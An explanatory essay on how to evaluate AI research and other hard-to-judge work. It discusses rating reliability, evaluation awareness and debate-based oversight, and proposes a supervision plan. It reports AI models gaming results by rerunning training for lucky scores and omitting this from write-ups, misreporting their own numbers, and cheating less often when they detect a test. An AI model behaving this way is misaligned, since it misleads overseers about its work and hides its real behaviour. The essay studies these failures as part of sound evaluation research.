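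Ratings are the best available signal mainly in conceptual work. Where an experiment is possible, its result can correct a misleading impression. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable's method achieved no real improvement.

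A rater who read only the write-ups would have thought better of both models. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets a useless method benefit from luck. If someone reports the best score from ten runs of such a method, it will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average. Fable described its reruns in its transcript as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up. Both models also wrote at length about mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods behind them.

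Other kinds of work offer later results too, with different drawbacks.

| Work | What a rater can judge at once | Later result | Drawback of that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | The idea and the write-up | Performance on new data | Repeated runs can produce lucky scores |
| Research ideas | The reasoning and the choice of experiment | Whether other researchers confirm and use the idea | It may take years |
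| Personal advice | Clarity, tone and accuracy | What the person did and how it turned out | Much depends on the person and on luck |
| Business strategy | The assumptions and the alternatives | Profit | Each company tries only one strategy at a time |
| Stories | How much the rater enjoyed them | How much other readers enjoy them | Readers' tastes differ |

A reader's rating of a story is already a sample of the result, so the main risk is that the raters don't resemble the eventual readers. A rating of a strategy doesn't sample its result, and Carlsmith notes that signals such as a company's profit are scarce and slow to arrive, which makes them hard to train on.

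### Rating the output or the process behind it

Epoch's researchers had the transcripts as well as the write-ups, so they could see that the models knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. For example, someone can assess whether a string theory textbook is accurate by checking its contents or by asking who wrote it and how.

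This distinction weakens the argument from therapy. A therapy rater scores the process, and the patient's recovery comes later. A reviewer of a research paper can already read much of the product, so the rating could be far more accurate, provided the reviewer can tell whether the research is sound.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. An author of each original paper, who was unusually well placed to judge the work, then graded the agent's paper from 1 to 6. One paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

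The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result, but they lacked judgement. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that might reveal when a model's data had changed, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Unlike Epoch's models, these agents did not hide their failures, but honest reporting was not enough to make the research good.

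Both papers would have scored high on a checklist that gave one point each for a literature review, experiments, robustness checks, stated limitations and reproducible code. That checklist would have repeated the mistake that put Therapist A ahead of Therapist B.

The agents also asked AI reviewers for feedback. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the experts found later. But it listed these faults among many minor complaints, and the agents treated every complaint as similarly serious. They narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of changing the research. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that nobody should trust this tool on its own. The agents' own program may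 not be a good judge either. Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether it recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

The experts' grades have limits too. The graders saw only two papers, knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The developers have since released stronger models. But a second agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions.

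Reviewers of human research usually have some reason to believe the author was trying to get things right. Carlsmith points out that such evidence is harder to get with AI systems, so reviewers have to check the output more carefully. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum user describes reading solutions in which Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code. The solutions seemed so honest that the graders who had marked them as cheating appeared to be wrong.

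Rubrics that score each step of a model's process can detect a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, according to Chen and colleagues. But this works only if the record of those steps is informative. Developers commonly have one model read another's actions and written reasoning, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

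### How far the causes of weak ratings carry over

Experts disagree about research much as they do about therapy. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. If they had chosen that quarter at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5% of the decisions, so kappa is only about 0.33.

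About half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. If a score's reliability is therefore 0.5, the score's correlation with even a perfect measure of a paper's value can't exceed √0.5, or about 0.71.

Seven years later, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence checked what had become of the 2014 papers. Reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations among the accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among the rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Citations are a crude measure of value, and the accepted papers may have been too alike for scores to separate them. Still, the result resembles the finding that the best and worst CBT therapists differed in their results while the rest were hard to rank.

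Responsiveness matters in research too. A large, obvious effect may need one experiment, while a doubtful one may need ten, so counting experiments will not show how well a researcher worked.

Recovery is hard to predict partly because most of what determines it is outside the therapist's control. This is much less of a problem for a story or a proof, whose quality depends almost entirely on the text. A rater who knew what to look for could predict that quality far better than anyone can predict recovery. Advice and strategy are more like therapy, because a person may ignore good advice and a poor strategy may succeed in a good year.

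The argument is therefore strongest for advice and strategy, where results depend heavily on other people and arrive late. It applies partly to research ideas, because expert reviewers are unreliable but can see more of the product. It is weakest for work whose value lies in the text itself. Developers cannot use the correlation of 0.17 to predict the figure in any of these fields.

### What repeated runs make possible

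A developer can give an AI system the same task as often as the budget allows, whereas a therapist can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. This repetition can make measurement far more precise. With Goldberg and colleagues' therapists, an average over five sessions had a reliability of just 0.41. If differences between versions of an AI system account for only 12% of the variation in its scores, as differences between therapists did in their data, averages over 200 runs of each version will have a reliability of 0.96.

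The developer needs a range of tasks as well, because a version that does well on one may do badly on another. Long tasks are also hard to repeat. Kirgis and colleagues' findings rest on five runs, two of them pilots, and each full-length run took days and needed an expert to grade the paper.

### Work that the judge doesn't understand

A clinical supervisor has usually done the trainee's job, but people who supervise an AI system may have to judge work that they could not have produced and do not fully understand. Training also pushes the system towards whatever they reward, which risks overoptimisation.

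Carlsmith imagines a large team of ordinary online workers who have to assess a new piece of string theory. Splitting the job into small questions or listening to AI systems argue about it might not help them much. However, Carlsmith thinks that research at the level of the best human experts is substantially easier to evaluate than research far beyond it, and that expert-level AI systems could then help improve evaluation methods.

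### Models that notice the test

Therapists often know which session a rater will hear, and AI models can also suspect that they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving any differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of the model, which linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little or nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

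Two experiments measured the effect more directly. In the first, peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. This was a quick test of a single added line, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

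The other experiment, in Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

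The two results may be compatible. The line added for Fable 5.2 disclosed that there was a test and hinted at what it measured. If knowing the objective matters more than knowing about the test, training on a rubric makes the problem worse, because it teaches the model what the raters want.

Developers can choose what to rate afterwards, as in the anxiety trial that recorded every session. With users' consent, they can compare conversations from real use with the model's behaviour in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that look for failures.

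### Testing oversight with hidden answers

Researchers have proposed ways to help a judge who knows less than the system under review. In assisted evaluation, an AI system might point out possible faults or break a hard question into easier ones. In debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and the judge picks a winner. Researchers test these methods on questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't, comparing how often the judge is right with and without the help.

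Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate in this way in 2023, with human debaters. The questions were about short stories that only the debaters could read. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and both could show the judge short quotations. For comparison, other judges heard from a single expert, who argued for a wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from one expert.

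Studies that compare therapy ratings with recovery have the same design, and both kinds of test depend on having a result to reveal.

Success on such questions leaves much untested. Michael's judges lacked a document, and a well-chosen quotation could make up for that, but no quotation can show that a research programme is promising. A judge may also have all the relevant documents and still not understand them.

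Researchers can't calculate accuracy where no right answer exists. They can measure whether debate makes judges agree more or feel more confident, but a persuasive debater could achieve both without improving anyone's judgement. Carlsmith acknowledges that oversight experiments are harder in conceptual fields, because the truth is less accessible and experts disagree about what good work looks like. Researchers can study oversight in easier fields, but they would still need to test whether the lessons carry over.

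Questions that will be answered later are a useful middle ground. For example, researchers could ask judges to predict the result of an unpublished experiment after hearing two AI systems argue about it. This would be closer to real research than asking questions about a story, but it would cover only questions that an experiment can settle.

### A supervision plan for one task

Suppose a company runs customer-service chatbots for many businesses. When a chatbot develops a fault, such as inventing refund rules, an AI research assistant writes a two-page plan for finding the cause. The company wants to train the assistant to write better plans. Nobody can mark a plan right or wrong by reading it, but the company can later find out whether the investigation led to a repair that worked.

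The scale needs to reward judgement as well as effort. It has four items, each scored from 0 to 4.

| Item | Description of a 0 | Description of a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Tests a minor cause because it is easy to test | Starts with the test that would teach the team most |
| Competing causes | Any result would fit several explanations | Each likely result would rule out an explanation |
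| Amount of work | Too few cases to show anything, or many needless experiments | As much work as the question needs |
| Giving up | No result would change the plan | States which result would end this line of work |

The third item deducts marks for unnecessary work, so the assistant can't raise its score by adding experiments. A plan fails, whatever its score, if it would expose customers' private data or let the team report only the best of several runs.

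Three researchers who have investigated similar faults rate the plans without knowing which version of the assistant wrote them. None of them is responsible for launching the assistant. They practise together on 20 plans and then score another 60 independently. Three other researchers, who never see the scale, read two plans for the same fault and choose the one they would rather carry out. Their choices can reveal flaws that the scale misses.

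The company requires every item to have a single-rater ICC for absolute agreement of at least 0.50. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three raters then has a reliability of at least 0.75. If an item falls short, the company first looks for ambiguous wording, rewrites the item and tries again with new plans. If agreement is still low, it leaves the item out of the reward and asks the raters whether they hold different standards. An LLM judge may score plans during training only if it agrees with the researchers' average about as well as each researcher agrees with the average of the other two.

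Before any training, the company checks whether the scores predict results. It takes 85 faults and has the assistant write two plans for each. Because both plans concern the same fault, an easy fault can't make one of them look better. AI agents carry out the experiments, since Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could handle the engineering. The agents must log every run, and a person checks their conclusions against the logs. Engineers then apply the repair recommended by each investigation to a separate copy of the chatbot. The company randomly assigns customers to the two copies and counts how often the fault recurs over the next six weeks. The agents never see these new conversations.

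Training goes ahead only if the higher-scoring plan leads to the better repair in at least 52 of the 85 pairs. A useless score would pass about 3% of the time. A score that picks the better plan 65% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, would pass about 80% of the time. If the correlation were only 0.17, the score would pick the better plan about 55% of the time and pass about 17% of the time. The company can accept usually rejecting a score this weak, because it would be a poor reward.

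During training, the researchers who have not seen the scale regularly compare 100 plans from the latest version with 100 from the best earlier one. If the latest version wins fewer than 45 comparisons in two checks in a row, the company stops training and goes back to the best earlier version, even if the latest version's score is still rising. If the two versions were equally good, a single check would be this bad by chance about 14% of the time, but two particular checks in a row would both be this bad only about 2% of the time.

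These researchers could also come to prefer plans that only look convincing, so before release the company repeats the six-week test on 85 new faults. For each fault, it tests one plan from the original assistant and one from the trained version. It releases the trained version only if that version's plans lead to the better repair for at least 52 of the 85 faults.
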